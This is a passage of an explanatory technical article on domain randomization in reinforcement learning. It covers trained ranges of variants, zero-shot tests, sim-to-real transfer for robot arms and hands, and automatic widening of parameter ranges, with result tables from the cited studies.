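# Domain randomization and training over rule variants as preparation for change

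## Preparing for change by training on many variants

Domain randomization is a method of training a machine-learning agent, such as the control software of a robot, for conditions that its designers cannot know in advance. The agent practices in many versions of its world, which may differ in friction, weight, lighting or layout, and a program picks a new version at random each time the agent starts over. Roboticists adopted the method around 2017 so that software trained in a simulator would work on real robots. Training on computer-generated game levels or on many different sets of rules follows the same principle.

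### Agents, episodes and policies

These methods belong to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The *environment* is whatever the agent acts on. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and chooses an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which may be negative. An *episode* is a run of steps from start to end. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the examples of a robot, whose episode ends when it reaches its goal or falls, and a drone, whose episode may end when its battery is empty. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode. When episodes have no natural end, researchers shrink rewards by a constant factor for each step of delay so that the sum stays finite, but this isn't necessary when the number of steps is fixed.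 The *policy* is the learned rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. Training changes the policy over many episodes to increase the return.

Suppose a robot crosses a floor in 20 steps, moving either fast or slowly at each step. A fast step gives a reward of 10 on a firm floor but -20 on ice, because the robot slides. A slow step gives 4 on either floor. The robot isn't told which floor it is on, and its sensors can't distinguish the two. Each crossing is one episode, and moving slowly throughout gives a return of 80.

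The firm floor and the icy one are two *variants* (also called contexts or domains) of the same environment. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines the term so that the agent has the same actions in every variant, and the choice of variant determines everything else, including where an episode starts, what each action does, what reward it brings and what the agent observes. A variant can therefore be a friction value, the random seed from which a program builds a game level (*procedural generation*), or a set of rules. A *rule variant* changes what actions or objects do, or what counts as success, rather than only a number or the layout.

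The *trained range* is the set of variants that training can draw. Domain randomization looks for a single policy with the highest average return over that set. For a policy π, and with p(c) for the chance of drawing variant c, the quantity to maximize is

J(π) = Σ p(c) × R(π, c),

where R(π, c) is the return that π can expect in variant c and the sum runs over the whole trained range. For the robot there are only two terms, the chance of a firm floor times the return on a firm floor and the chance of ice times the return on ice. Whoever sets up the training chooses those chances.

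Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, calls a policy context-aware if it receives the variant c as an input, for instance from a sensor that weighs the robot's load, and context-oblivious if it does not. Domain randomization normally produces context-oblivious policies. Policies also differ in whether they have memory. A *memoryless policy* acts on the current observation alone. A *policy with memory* also uses what happened earlier in the episode, usually through a recurrent network, which is a neural network that carries a running summary from each step to the next. In the floor example, a memoryless policy has only the present sensor reading, which is the same on ice as on firm ground, while a policy with memory could take into account how its first fast step turned out.

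Researchers check whether the preparation has worked with a *zero-shot test*, in which they run the finished policy in a variant it has not trained on and allow no further training. Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024), in *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a four-legged robot that has to walk through worlds with different friction and gravity. If it could try each world several times, it could use the early attempts to refine its gait, but in a zero-shot test it gets only one attempt. When Kirk and colleagues wrote their survey, much research still tested policies in the same environment they had trained in, which is like testing an image classifier on its training images.

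Researchers usually report a zero-shot score together with the *generalization gap*, which is the average return on the training variants minus the average return on unseen variants from the same generator. A small gap means little unless the return is also known, because an agent that acts at random does equally badly on both sets and has a gap of about zero. Kirk and colleagues recommend looking first at performance on the unseen variants and using the gap as a supplement.

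### Preparing in advance, or noticing and adapting

Training on many variants prepares an agent before anything changes. Alternatively, the agent can notice a change during use and alter its behavior then. Balloch's doctoral dissertation, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2024), calls the first approach robustness and the second adaptation, and illustrates what adaptation requires with a daily drive to work. If construction closes the usual road, a commuter who has tried other routes and remembers them can switch easily, while one who has never left the usual road must search more or less at random. The dissertation also describes a change that is easier to miss, in which a junction that used to take many minutes now clears quickly. The old route still works, so only a commuter who reconsiders it from time to time will benefit.

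*Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (Peng, Balloch and Riedl, 2021) tested adaptation in the board game Monopoly. The agents first trained under the normal rules against a fixed, hand-written opponent, which they beat in about 48 percent of games. When the experiment introduced house rules, such as raising the price of some properties to $1,499 or cutting the rent on some to nothing, the agents' win rate dropped to about 25 percent. After further training under the new rules, their win rate recovered to about 50 percent. This training took place offline, not during a game, so the result shows that the agents could relearn but not how well they would have done if they had to learn while playing.

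No experimenter tells an agent in use that the rules have changed. It must first check whether conditions still fit its training and then learn the new rules, which takes time. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), a scale-model car needed about 10,000 steps to adjust to one isolated change in the way it drove, and about 40,000 to adjust from the simulator to the real car. During those steps, the car drove with a policy that did not yet fit. A neural network that trains only on data from the changed world may also lose what it could do before, which most researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

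Kirk and colleagues argue for preparation because of these difficulties. They say reinforcement learning is mostly too slow and too unsafe to do from scratch in the real world, so a policy has to be reasonably good when it is first used, even if it keeps learning afterwards. They also argue that in high-stakes settings somebody will want to verify or audit the policy, at some expense. A fixed policy needs only one audit, while one that keeps updating itself would need another after each update.

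To prepare an agent for change, somebody has to decide which changes to prepare it for. Balloch grants that preparation is often simple and that an agent with varied training will generally be less sensitive even to changes it has never seen. But the agent can prepare for only a limited set of changes, and in a complicated world the data and computing power needed to make adaptation unnecessary may be out of reach. Adaptation has the advantage of not depending on the type of change. Balloch is mainly concerned with what he calls a novelty, a "sudden, unanticipatable, previously unseen change", which nobody could have deliberately included in training. A novelty that affects the rules is an *unforeseen rule change*. Preparation can still help with such a change, but only if what the agent learned from the training variants carries over to it.

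Preparing for change and adapting to it can overlap. A policy with memory can behave differently on ice and on firm ground without any retraining, because it uses its memory of the first few steps to choose later actions. Kirk and colleagues allow such a policy in zero-shot tests because it has not trained on the test variant. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, classify the same behavior as adaptation because the agent uses experience from the changed world, even though its network's weights stay fixed. Both classifications are reasonable, and they differ only in terminology as long as it is clear what happened before use and what happened during it. Here a policy with memory counts as a product of preparation, because it learned to respond by training on variants.

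The central question is then whether training on many variants, with or without memory, can replace detecting a change and adapting to it during use. If it can, an operator can deploy a robot with a frozen policy and audit it once. Otherwise, the robot also needs a way to detect that its training no longer applies, and a way to learn or to stop.

### Interpolation, unseen combinations and extrapolation

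Zero-shot tests vary widely in difficulty. Kirk and colleagues distinguish them with an example in which each variant is defined by two numbers, ground friction and gravity strength. During training, one of the two varies between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. On a chart with friction on one axis and gravity on the other, the trained variants form two lines that meet in a corner.

A test with friction 0.7 and gravity 1 is *interpolation*, because the variant lies inside the trained range even if training never drew exactly 0.7. A test with friction 0.5 and gravity 0.5 is an *unseen combination*, because each value occurred in training but the two never occurred together. A test with friction 0.2, or with friction 1.1 and gravity 1.5, is *extrapolation*, because at least one value lies outside the trained range.

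In the middle case, training can never draw friction 0.5 together with gravity 0.5, so strictly that variant is outside the trained range. It is called an unseen combination because each value appears in training separately. The survey also describes unseen combinations geometrically, as variants inside the convex hull of the trained range, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains the range. In this example the hull is a triangle and the point (0.5, 0.5) falls outside it, although the survey lists that point as an unseen combination, so only the description based on seen values fits the example.

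Unseen combinations of values can be hard even when the values themselves are not extreme. A policy trained only on varying friction at normal gravity has had no chance to learn that friction and gravity can vary independently. Kirk and colleagues point out that the test would be easier if the two had varied together during training, even over a narrow range.

This scheme works for ordered quantities but less well for categories. The floor example has two variants with nothing between them, so a third kind of floor, such as deep sand, would be outside the trained range. Rules are often categorical too. Generated levels pose a different difficulty because a random seed is only a label. Seed 12 does not lie between seeds 11 and 13 in any useful sense. Kirk and colleagues conclude that a test built purely on seeds can show how performance depends on the number of training levels, but not which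 kinds of difference between levels the policy can handle.

Passing a test also shows only that a policy can handle the kind of change the test contained. Wibowo and colleagues list five parts of the interaction that can change: where an episode starts, how the agent observes the world, how the policy's choices turn into actions, what those actions do, and how the reward is determined. Success under new lighting, which changes only the observations, is not evidence that the policy will work on a new surface, which changes what its actions do. The studies that Wibowo and colleagues examined each tested only some of the five, and the best method depended on which part changed.

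### Change between episodes and change within one

Under the survey's definition, the variant can change only between episodes, so whatever the robot finds out about the floor on step 1 of an episode still holds on step 20.

Biedenkapp considers this a poor match for the real world, where some conditions last a whole episode, some change occasionally within one, and some drift constantly. In one of his examples, a robot leaves a paved footpath to let a pedestrian pass. Friction changes abruptly when the robot reaches the grass, then stays roughly constant until the robot returns to the path. Its battery, however, drains gradually, partly because of what the robot does.

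Movement in a scene does not always mean that the environment has changed. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of obstacles that shift by one cell at every step. The scene looks different each time, but the rule is fixed and a policy can learn it. If the obstacles begin to move two cells at a time, or at random, the environment has changed. Similarly, a robot's progress across a floor does not change the environment, but if its first ten steps are on firm ground and the eleventh is on ice, it has met a change in the middle of an episode.

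A designer can also try to prepare a policy for changes within an episode by letting the variant change during training episodes. Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026) do this in simulation in *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, using several patterns, including slow drift, regular waves and sudden jumps at random moments. However, they tested the finished policies only on variants that stayed constant for the whole episode. Their experiments therefore measure whether changing conditions improve training, but not how well a policy keeps up when conditions change during an episode.

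*An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) instead considers a robot that adapts after a change. The robot switches abruptly from the environment it trained in to another, and has to keep learning until its policy suits the new one.

Whether the floor can change during a crossing matters even for a policy that uses its memory well. If the floor stays the same throughout, one fast step at the start is enough to identify it. But if it can turn to ice partway, a robot that found firm ground on step 1 may be relying on outdated information by step 11.

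## Randomizing a simulator so that a policy works on a real robot

A real drone that learns to avoid walls by reinforcement learning will crash into some of them, and it has to stop between flights for a fresh battery. Simulated robots don't break, and many can run at once. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI trained a policy for several months on roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience.

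However, every simulator is wrong in some ways, and a policy can come to depend on the simulator's errors. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, give the example of friction, which simulators often underestimate. A policy trained with too little friction may send motor commands that are too weak to get the real robot moving. The *sim-to-real gap* is how much less return a policy trained in simulation gets in the real environment than the best policy for that environment would get. Since nobody knows the best policy for a real robot, the studies below instead compare success in simulation with success on the robot.

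Domain randomization varies the simulator's inaccuracies from one episode to the next instead of removing them. The hope is that a policy that works in all the simulated variants will also work in the real world, as if the real world were one more variant.

### The training loop

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a seven-jointed robot arm to push a puck across a table to a target.

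1. The designers choose which simulator parameters to vary and give each one a range. Peng and colleagues varied 95 parameters. Each segment of the arm could weigh between a quarter and four times its default, and the table could stand between 73 and 77 centimeters high.
2. At the start of each episode, a program draws a value for every parameter and sets up the simulator accordingly. It also picks a random target for the puck. Most of the drawn values then stay the same until the episode ends.
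3. The policy runs in this variant for 100 steps, or about four seconds, while the program records the states, actions and rewards.
4. The learning algorithm adjusts the weights of the policy's neural network to raise the estimated return. Each update uses 128 recorded episodes, so a single update already mixes many variants.
5. The program draws new values and the cycle repeats. The arm's policy took about 8,000 updates and 100 million steps, which a cluster of 100 processor cores simulated in about eight hours.

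The policy never receives the drawn values, because nobody could supply them on the real robot. Peng and colleagues gave them instead to a second network, which estimates the expected return and guides the policy's updates. This network is needed only during training, so it can use information the robot will not have.

How the program draws a value also matters. Peng and colleagues varied joint damping, the resistance that slows a moving joint, from 0.2 to 20 times the default. They drew it on a logarithmic scale, which put damping below the default in about 35 percent of episodes. An even draw over the same range would have done so in only about 4 percent.

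Muratore and colleagues write the objective of this training in a form equivalent to

J(θ) = E_ξ [ E_τ [ Σ γᵗ × r(sₜ, aₜ) ] ].

This is the weighted average from the floor example, except that friction can now take any value in a range instead of one of two values. The sum is the return of one episode, where r(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ at step t, and the factor γ shrinks later rewards. E_τ averages over the episodes τ that chance can produce in one variant, and E_ξ averages over the variants, each given by a list ξ of drawn values. Training changes θ, the weights of the policy's network, to make J as large as possible. It cannot compute the average exactly, so it estimates it from the variants it draws.

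This formula does not include the real robot. A policy with a high J will work on the robot only if reality is close enough to some simulation in the training range. Reality never falls exactly within that range, because a simulator leaves out some physical effects that no choice of parameter values can reproduce. Randomization therefore has to make the policy tolerant enough to handle effects that nobody simulated.

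### What training varies

Designers vary appearance because rendered images don't look like camera images. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, gave every surface in a simulated scene a random color, gradient or checker pattern. They also varied the lights and added up to ten irrelevant objects. The simulated camera moved within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 centimeters, so nobody had to place the real camera precisely.

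Researchers randomize mass, friction, damping and the strength of the motors' response because these properties have been measured badly or not at all. They simulate delays because a real controller takes time to carry out a command. Peng and colleagues did this by randomly varying the time between actions on every step. Akkaya and colleagues also simulated backlash, the slack in a mechanism that lets a motor turn briefly before the joint moves.

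Sensor noise represents errors in what the robot measures. Akkaya and colleagues drew some of the noise once per episode, which resembles the error from a sensor mounted slightly askew, and some at every step.

Random pushes are forces applied to the robot or an object during an episode. They can represent a specific effect, such as a gust of wind against a drone, or stand in for effects the simulator leaves out. Akkaya and colleagues used neural networks with random weights to generate disturbances for the second purpose, after they had accounted for the effects they could name.

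Simulated objects do not need to look realistic. Muratore and colleagues note that random color patterns not found on any real object have made object detectors more robust. They know of no comparable benefit from physically impossible settings, such as negative masses, which can also make the simulation numerically unstable.

Some parameters are also awkward to change during an episode. Muratore and colleagues imagine a stack of cubes whose sizes change at every step. The cubes would separate or overlap, and correcting their positions would create movement with no physical cause. This is one reason most designers draw physical parameters once per episode, although they can easily change noise and pushes at every step.

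Designers normally don't randomize the reward. *Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) defines domain randomization so that it may alter any part of the task except the reward and the discount factor γ. This training prepares a robot for a heavier puck or a slower motor, but not for a change in its goal.

### Origins and early evidence

The idea predates the term "domain randomization". According to Muratore and colleagues, Jakobi and colleagues added random noise to simulated sensors and motors in 1995, and this was arguably the first time a robot controller was transferred from simulation to reality. Recent methods mostly vary the parameters of the simulator itself.

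In *CAD2RL*, Sadeghi and Levine (2016) trained a drone to fly indoors without using any real images. They built twelve simulated hallways, nine of them for training, and varied the textures, lighting and furniture. The network used one camera image to estimate how safe it would be to fly in each of 41 × 41 directions. The policy had some collisions on a real drone but did better than the methods they compared it with.

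Tobin and colleagues, who used the name domain randomization, trained one component of a robot's control instead of a whole policy. The component was a network that locates an object on a table. Its average error on 480 real photographs of eight geometric shapes was about 1.5 centimeters, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimeters on simulated images. Using the network's estimates and ordinary motion-planning software, a robot picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts in cluttered scenes.

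Their further experiments show that variety in training helps mainly with the kinds of mismatch it covers. Leaving irrelevant objects out of training hardly changed the error on a lone object, from 1.3 to 1.5 centimeters, but raised it from 1.8 to 7.2 centimeters when other objects were also on the real table. With 10,000 training images, accuracy also fell markedly when the scenes used fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures.

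Peng and colleagues extended randomization to the physics of a manipulation task. Their main policy, which had memory, succeeded in 89 percent of 28 trials on the real arm, compared with 91 percent in simulation. A policy trained without randomization failed all 10 of its real trials, but it also had no memory. It is fairer to compare it with a memoryless policy trained on varied physics, which succeeded in 67 percent of 12 trials.

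They also retrained the policy with memory several times, each time leaving one item out of the randomization. Without variation in the time between actions, its success on the real arm fell from 89 to 29 percent, and without sensor noise it fell to 25 percent. Fixing the puck's friction reduced it to 48 percent, and fixing the masses of the arm's segments reduced it to 64 percent. Each figure comes from only 12 to 27 trials, so items with similar results could easily change order, but the drops from leaving out delays or noise are large, and a designer who considered only mass and friction would have missed both.

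Akkaya and colleagues measured the effect of varied appearance most directly. Using only synthetic images, they trained a network to estimate a Rubik's cube's position, orientation and face angles from three camera images. They obtained the true values for real images from a motion-tracking system and a cube with built-in sensors. They trained each version three times and reported the best result.

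| Training images | Where tested | Orientation error | Position error | Top-face angle error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized | Simulation | 6.52° | 2.63 mm | 11.95° |
| Randomized | Real images | 7.81° | 6.47 mm | 15.92° |
| Not randomized | Simulation | 3.95° | 2.97 mm | 8.56° |
| Not randomized | Real images | 128.83° | 69.40 mm | 85.33° |

In simulation, the network trained without randomization had smaller orientation and position errors than the one trained with it. On real images, its orientation estimates were no better than random guesses, which are wrong by about 126 degrees on average, and its position error was larger than the simulated cube's width of 57 millimeters. No one could have predicted this failure from the simulated results. With randomization, the orientation error rose by little more than a degree between simulation and reality, although the position error more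 than doubled.

This experiment concerns only vision, so it cannot show whether varied physics helps the hand to turn a cube.

### Appearance and spatial factors in robot manipulation

Researchers later used randomization for walking robots, object detection and autonomous driving. They often varied everything at once, so it was hard to tell which factors helped. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) separated the factors' effects using more than 10,000 trials on real robots.

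They used a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. For each setting, the model learned to imitate 100 simulated demonstrations of a task. Unlike in the loop above, it did not learn from rewards, but the drawn variants still determined what it was trained on. The three appearance factors were background textures, lighting, and clutter on the table. The two spatial factors were table height, which varied by up to 3 centimeters either way, and camera position, which moved by up to 1 centimeter.

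The real tests changed one thing at a time, either the background, the lighting, the clutter or the objects, and also moved the objects around the tabletop. Each setting had 260 real trials per task, or 520 for the cup task. The table gives the percentage of real trials that succeeded when the factors varied once per episode. The last column is the unweighted average of the five tasks.

| Varied in training | Ring bell | Place cup | Hammer block | Stack bowls | Lift two bottles | Average |
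|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.7 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 26.2 | 1.5 | 7.2 |
| Clutter | 3.1 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 27.3 | 4.6 | 8.4 |
| Lighting | 12.3 | 8.6 | 4.6 | 31.5 | 7.3 | 12.9 |
| Background | 11.5 | 10.2 | 2.7 | 40.4 | 12.3 | 15.4 |
| Camera position | 23.5 | 17.5 | 4.6 | 42.3 | 16.2 | 20.8 |
| Table height | 36.9 | 24.8 | 6.5 | 49.6 | 15.4 | 26.6 |
| Table height, camera position and background | 47.7 | 33.5 | 8.5 | 60.0 | 21.2 | 34.2 |
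| All five | 49.7 | 41.0 | 11.5 | 63.1 | 23.8 | 37.8 |

On average, either spatial factor alone helped more than any single appearance factor, but adding appearance factors to the spatial ones gave some further improvement. The 47.7 percent in the main results for the bell task with table height, camera position and background combined needs caution, because the detailed trial counts do not match it and are identical to those for the bottle task.

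Jin and colleagues suggest that spatial variety strengthens the connection between what the model sees and how it moves. A simpler explanation also fits the detailed counts, which is that the variation may mainly have compensated for small differences between the simulated and real positions of the table and camera. In the plainest real setup, with the training objects, a white background, no clutter and no unusual lighting, the model trained without variation rang the bell in only 1 of 20 trials, while the model trained with varied table heights did so in 14 of 20.

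Changing the camera position at every step, rather than once per episode, raised success on the real robot by about 3 to 8 percentage points, depending on the task. Doing the same with the background raised it by about 2 to 13 points, and with lighting it made almost no difference. Jin and colleagues kept table height and clutter fixed within each episode, because changing them midway would have disrupted the task.

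Reinforcement learning also improved the model, even without randomization. In a separate experiment with a slightly modified model, the average success rate on the real robot was 5.6 percent after imitation alone. Reinforcement learning in a simulator with no variation raised it to 33.4 percent, and adding randomization to that training raised it to 42.8 percent. On these tasks, practice in a single variant therefore provided much of the improvement that varied demonstrations did. Even the best of these models failed in more than half of its real trials.

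### Calibrating the simulator instead

The main alternative to randomization is to measure the real system and adjust the simulator to match it, which engineers call system identification. Akkaya and colleagues did this by sending the same commands to their real robot hand and the simulated one, recording the joint positions, and adjusting the simulator's parameters to minimize the difference. They also found an error in the model's structure. In the simulated fingers, two linked joints moved by about the same amount, while in the real fingers one bent before the other. No parameter value could have corrected that, so they added simulated tendons and pulleys. The policy's performance improved significantly.

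Calibration lets the policy specialize. If somebody has weighed the puck, for example, the policy does not have to handle one four times as heavy. But Tobin and colleagues describe calibration as slow and error-prone, and simulators still omit effects such as bending parts, wear and the movement of fluids. Measurements also go out of date as the robot wears.

The unrandomized policy failed on Peng and colleagues' real arm, but they had done little calibration, and the same commands produced considerably different movements in the real and simulated arms, so the failure isn't evidence against calibration. Their result shows that randomization can make up for a poorly calibrated simulator, but not how a policy trained in a carefully calibrated one would have done. They expected more calibration to improve their own results too.

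Calibration and randomization combine well in practice, because calibration can supply a center for the trained range and randomization can cover the remaining error. Akkaya and colleagues began training the hand's policy in a single variant based on measurements of the real robot and widened the range from there. They calibrated the Rubik's cube only roughly, since they wanted just a plausible starting point. Statistical methods can also estimate how uncertain each measurement is, so that the designer can draw values from a distribution of matching width. Some parameters may need little measurement. Tobin and colleagues placed their simulated camera by hand near the real camera's position and let the random shifts cover the inaccuracy.

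Making the simulator more realistic can also help. Jin and colleagues found that more realistic images raised success on the real robot, although the benefit leveled off after a moderate improvement. Realistic physics helped less. However, they tested it against extreme distortions, including gravity of 0.05 instead of 9.81 meters per second squared, so the result is weak evidence about how much correcting an ordinary friction error would help.

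Calibration can also continue while the policy trains. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018) introduced a method that repeatedly runs the policy on the real robot and then adjusts the range of simulated variants. According to *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World* (2020), the adjustments bring the policy's behavior in simulation closer to its behavior in reality. The method requires running the robot in its working conditions before training is finished. If nobody can do that, the designer has to choose the range without such data.

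## Setting and widening the range of variants

A designer who sets the trained range by hand may make it too narrow to include the conditions that the real robot will meet, or so wide that it contains variants difficult enough to slow training or make it fail.

Some variants are impossible to solve. Mehta and colleagues trained agents in Lunar Lander, a simulated game in which a spacecraft has to touch down gently, and varied the strength of its main engine, which is normally 13. Training with strengths between 6 and 20 produced degenerate policies. They inspected the simulator and found that below about 8 the lander almost always hits the ground too fast, whatever the policy does, so they raised the lower limit to 8. A wide range can hurt performance even when every variant is solvable, because a single policy may become too cautious to do well in any of them. Tiboni, Klink and colleagues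 (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, describe randomization as trading optimal performance for robustness.

The choice of range can greatly change the result. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, trained simulated walking robots in one physics simulator and used another in place of the real world. They began with a default distribution centered on the first simulator's values for mass, damping and gravity, with the same spread for each. Then they repeatedly trained a policy, tested it in the second simulator and adjusted the centers and spreads. Over five repetitions, the adjusted distributions raised performance by an average of 102 percent for a one-legged robot and 80 percent for a two-legged one, and the smallest improvements were 28 and 19 percent. Nobody had tuned the default, so a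 careful designer might have started closer to the optimum. The search could also move the centers, so the improvement doesn't show whether the default was too narrow or too wide. The procedure needs repeated tests in the target environment.

### Moving the boundaries during training

Automatic domain randomization, which Akkaya and colleagues developed for their robot hand, adjusts the range while the policy trains and needs no tests on the robot. Every parameter has a lower and an upper boundary. Both start at the calibrated value, so the range has no width at first, and the program then adjusts them repeatedly.

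1. It draws a variant from the current range. It picks one parameter at random, tosses a coin to choose that parameter's lower or upper boundary, and sets the parameter to exactly that value. The other parameters keep the values it drew.
2. The policy runs for one episode in this variant. The program counts the successes, such as the number of times the hand turned the object to its target, and adds the count to a list kept for that boundary.
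3. When the list is long enough, the program averages it and empties it.
4. If the average is at or above a high threshold, the boundary moves outward by a fixed step. If it is at or below a low threshold, the boundary moves inward. Otherwise it stays where it is.

Suppose gravity currently ranges from 9.0 to 10.6 meters per second squared, the step is 0.2, and the thresholds are 10 and 20 successes. The program tests the upper boundary by setting gravity to 10.6. If the policy averages 23 successes, the boundary rises to 10.8. If it averages 15, the boundary stays at 10.6, and if it averages 8, the boundary falls to 10.4. The lower boundary has its own list, so the range can grow further on one side than on the other.

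Between these tests, the program runs ordinary training episodes, drawing every parameter from the current range. The policy also learns from the test episodes. According to Tiboni and colleagues, the original implementation spent half its training time at the boundaries.

The result of a boundary test also depends on the other parameters. As their ranges widen, the policy may start to fail at a gravity value it used to handle, and the boundary can move back. The tests do not deliberately set two parameters to their extremes at once, so a policy that passes all of them may still fail on some combinations within the ranges.

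By the end of training on the Rubik's cube, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 meters per second squared and the cube's mass from 36 to 158 grams. Gravity on Earth varies by less than one percent, so its range in training had grown far beyond any possible measurement error. Akkaya and colleagues wanted such wide ranges because they hypothesized that a policy with memory will learn to adjust its behavior to the current variant if it trains on too many variants to memorize a solution for each.

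### Measuring the width of a range

Akkaya and colleagues describe the width of the whole range with one number, its *entropy*. When the program draws each parameter evenly between its boundaries, the formula is

H = (1/d) × Σ log(φᵢᴴ − φᵢᴸ),

where d is the number of parameters, and φᵢᴸ and φᵢᴴ are the lower and upper boundaries of parameter i. It follows from the general definition of entropy, which is the average of −log p over the values drawn, where p is the probability density. An even draw over an interval of width w has density 1/w everywhere, so its entropy is log w. The entropies of independent parameters add up, and dividing by d gives the average per parameter. Because the logarithm is the natural one, the unit is the nat, and Akkaya and colleagues report nats per dimension.

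The entropy H is the average of the logarithms of the widths, so e^H is the geometric mean of the widths. For example, two parameters with widths 0.5 and 2 have an entropy of 0 and a geometric mean width of 1. The widest range that Akkaya and colleagues reached on a block-turning task had an entropy of 0.393, or a mean width of about 1.48. The hand-set ranges had an entropy of −0.348, or a mean width of about 0.71.

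The automatic ranges were about 2.1 times as wide per parameter. This ratio is more informative than either width alone, because the widths are in the parameters' own units. With ten parameters, ranges 2.1 times as wide in each would cover a volume of parameter combinations roughly 1,650 times as large.

The −0.348 figure is an upper bound. Akkaya and colleagues obtained it by freezing the policy they had trained on the hand-set ranges and letting the algorithm move the boundaries until they settled. Entropy also doesn't show which parameters' ranges have widened, because doubling the range of an unimportant parameter raises it as much as doubling the range of friction.

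### Results on the robot hand

In the block-turning task, the hand has to rotate a block to a target orientation and receives a new target after each success. A trial ends when the hand reaches 50 successes, drops the block, or takes too long. Akkaya and colleagues tested each policy in 10 trials on the robot and in 500 simulated trials, which always used the manually set ranges. The figures after the ± signs are standard errors.

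| Range during training | Entropy | Mean successes in simulation | Mean successes on the robot | Median on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | −0.348 or less | 42.5 | 2.7 ± 1.1 | 1 |
| Automatic, small | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 ± 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Automatic, medium | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 ± 1.2 | 2 |
| Automatic, large | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 ± 3.6 | 11.5 |
| Automatic, XL | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 ± 4.0 | 12.5 |
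| Automatic, XXL | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 ± 6.4 | 42 |

The policy trained on hand-set ranges did well in simulation but poorly on the robot, where it averaged 2.7 successes. The policy trained on the widest automatic range averaged 32.0, but the policies with the two widest ranges (XL and XXL) trained for longer and on more computers. The fair comparison is with the policy trained on the large automatic range, which averaged 13.3 successes. It and the hand-set policy both trained for almost 14 days with the same settings apart from the ranges.

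That difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance in 10 trials, but it comes from only one trained policy of each kind, and repeating the training could give different results. The small, medium and large rows are snapshots from a single run, so the policies with wider ranges also had more training.

The hand-set ranges had worked better in an earlier OpenAI project, where a policy trained on them averaged 18.8 successes. When Akkaya and colleagues ran the same policy on their newer setup, it averaged 4.0, presumably because they had since modified both the hand and the simulator. Nobody had retuned the ranges, which had originally taken months to set by hand. The table therefore compares automatic ranges with outdated manual ones, not with the best ranges a designer could produce. The drop also shows how quickly a working policy can fail after fairly ordinary changes to a machine.

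The Rubik's cube was harder. The hand had to carry out moves chosen by an ordinary solver program. For convenience, Akkaya and colleagues started with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which takes the same movements as solving it. A full scramble required 43 successes, 26 of them face rotations and 17 turns of the whole cube.

With equal training, the policy from hand-set ranges averaged 1.8 successes and the one from automatic ranges 3.8, and neither completed half a scramble. The best policy, after months of training, averaged 26.8 successes. It completed half the scramble in 6 of 10 trials and the full scramble in 2. Two full scrambles in 10 trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 3 to 56 percent. In these trials, sensors built into the cube measured the angles of its faces. When the same policy relied on cameras alone, it averaged 12.8 successes and never completed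 the full scramble.

A wider range explains only part of the improvement. The two best policies had almost the same entropy, 0.467 and 0.479, yet averaged 17.8 and 26.8 successes. Chance could explain much of that difference, since the standard errors are above 4. Akkaya and colleagues also kept improving the simulator, the network and the algorithm during those months.

They used the same algorithm to widen the variation in the rendered images that trained the cube's vision network. The benefit was small. The error on real images was about a third of a degree lower for the cube's orientation and about two degrees lower for the top face than with hand-set ranges.

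### Growing ranges and fixed wide ranges

If a wide range is good for a policy, a designer could find a suitable one once and then train on it from the beginning. Akkaya and colleagues tested this in simulation. They trained a policy from scratch on each of the small, medium, large and XL ranges from the block-turning experiment, keeping the range fixed. They trained another policy on a range that started at a single variant and grew. All the policies trained for the same length of time and were tested on the hand-set ranges.

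The policy with the growing range reached high performance much sooner than the others. Among the policies with fixed ranges, those with wider ranges took longer to learn. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that on a sufficiently difficult task a wide fixed range would make learning impossible, because an untrained policy would almost never succeed and so would receive too little reward to learn from. A growing range avoids this by starting with a range the policy can learn and adding difficulty later, an approach researchers call a *curriculum*.

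The experiment included no robot trials, so it shows that growing the range makes training faster but not that it improves transfer to reality. The speed still matters, because a wide range is impractical if training on it takes too long.

### Widening under a success constraint

Testing one boundary at a time uses a lot of episodes. DORAEMON, the method of Tiboni and colleagues, estimates how far it can widen the range from the ordinary training episodes. It looks for the most varied distribution in which the policy still succeeds often enough:

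maximize H(ν) subject to G(π, ν) ≥ α.

Here ν is the distribution from which the program draws variants, and H(ν) is its entropy. G(π, ν) is the probability that policy π succeeds in a variant drawn from ν, and α is the success rate the designer requires. The designer also has to define success, for instance as a box ending up within 3 centimeters of its target.

After each batch of K training episodes, the program considers new distributions close to the current one. It estimates the success rate under each by reweighting the episodes it already has:

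Ĝ = (1/K) × Σ [ν_new(ξₖ) / ν_old(ξₖ)] × σₖ,

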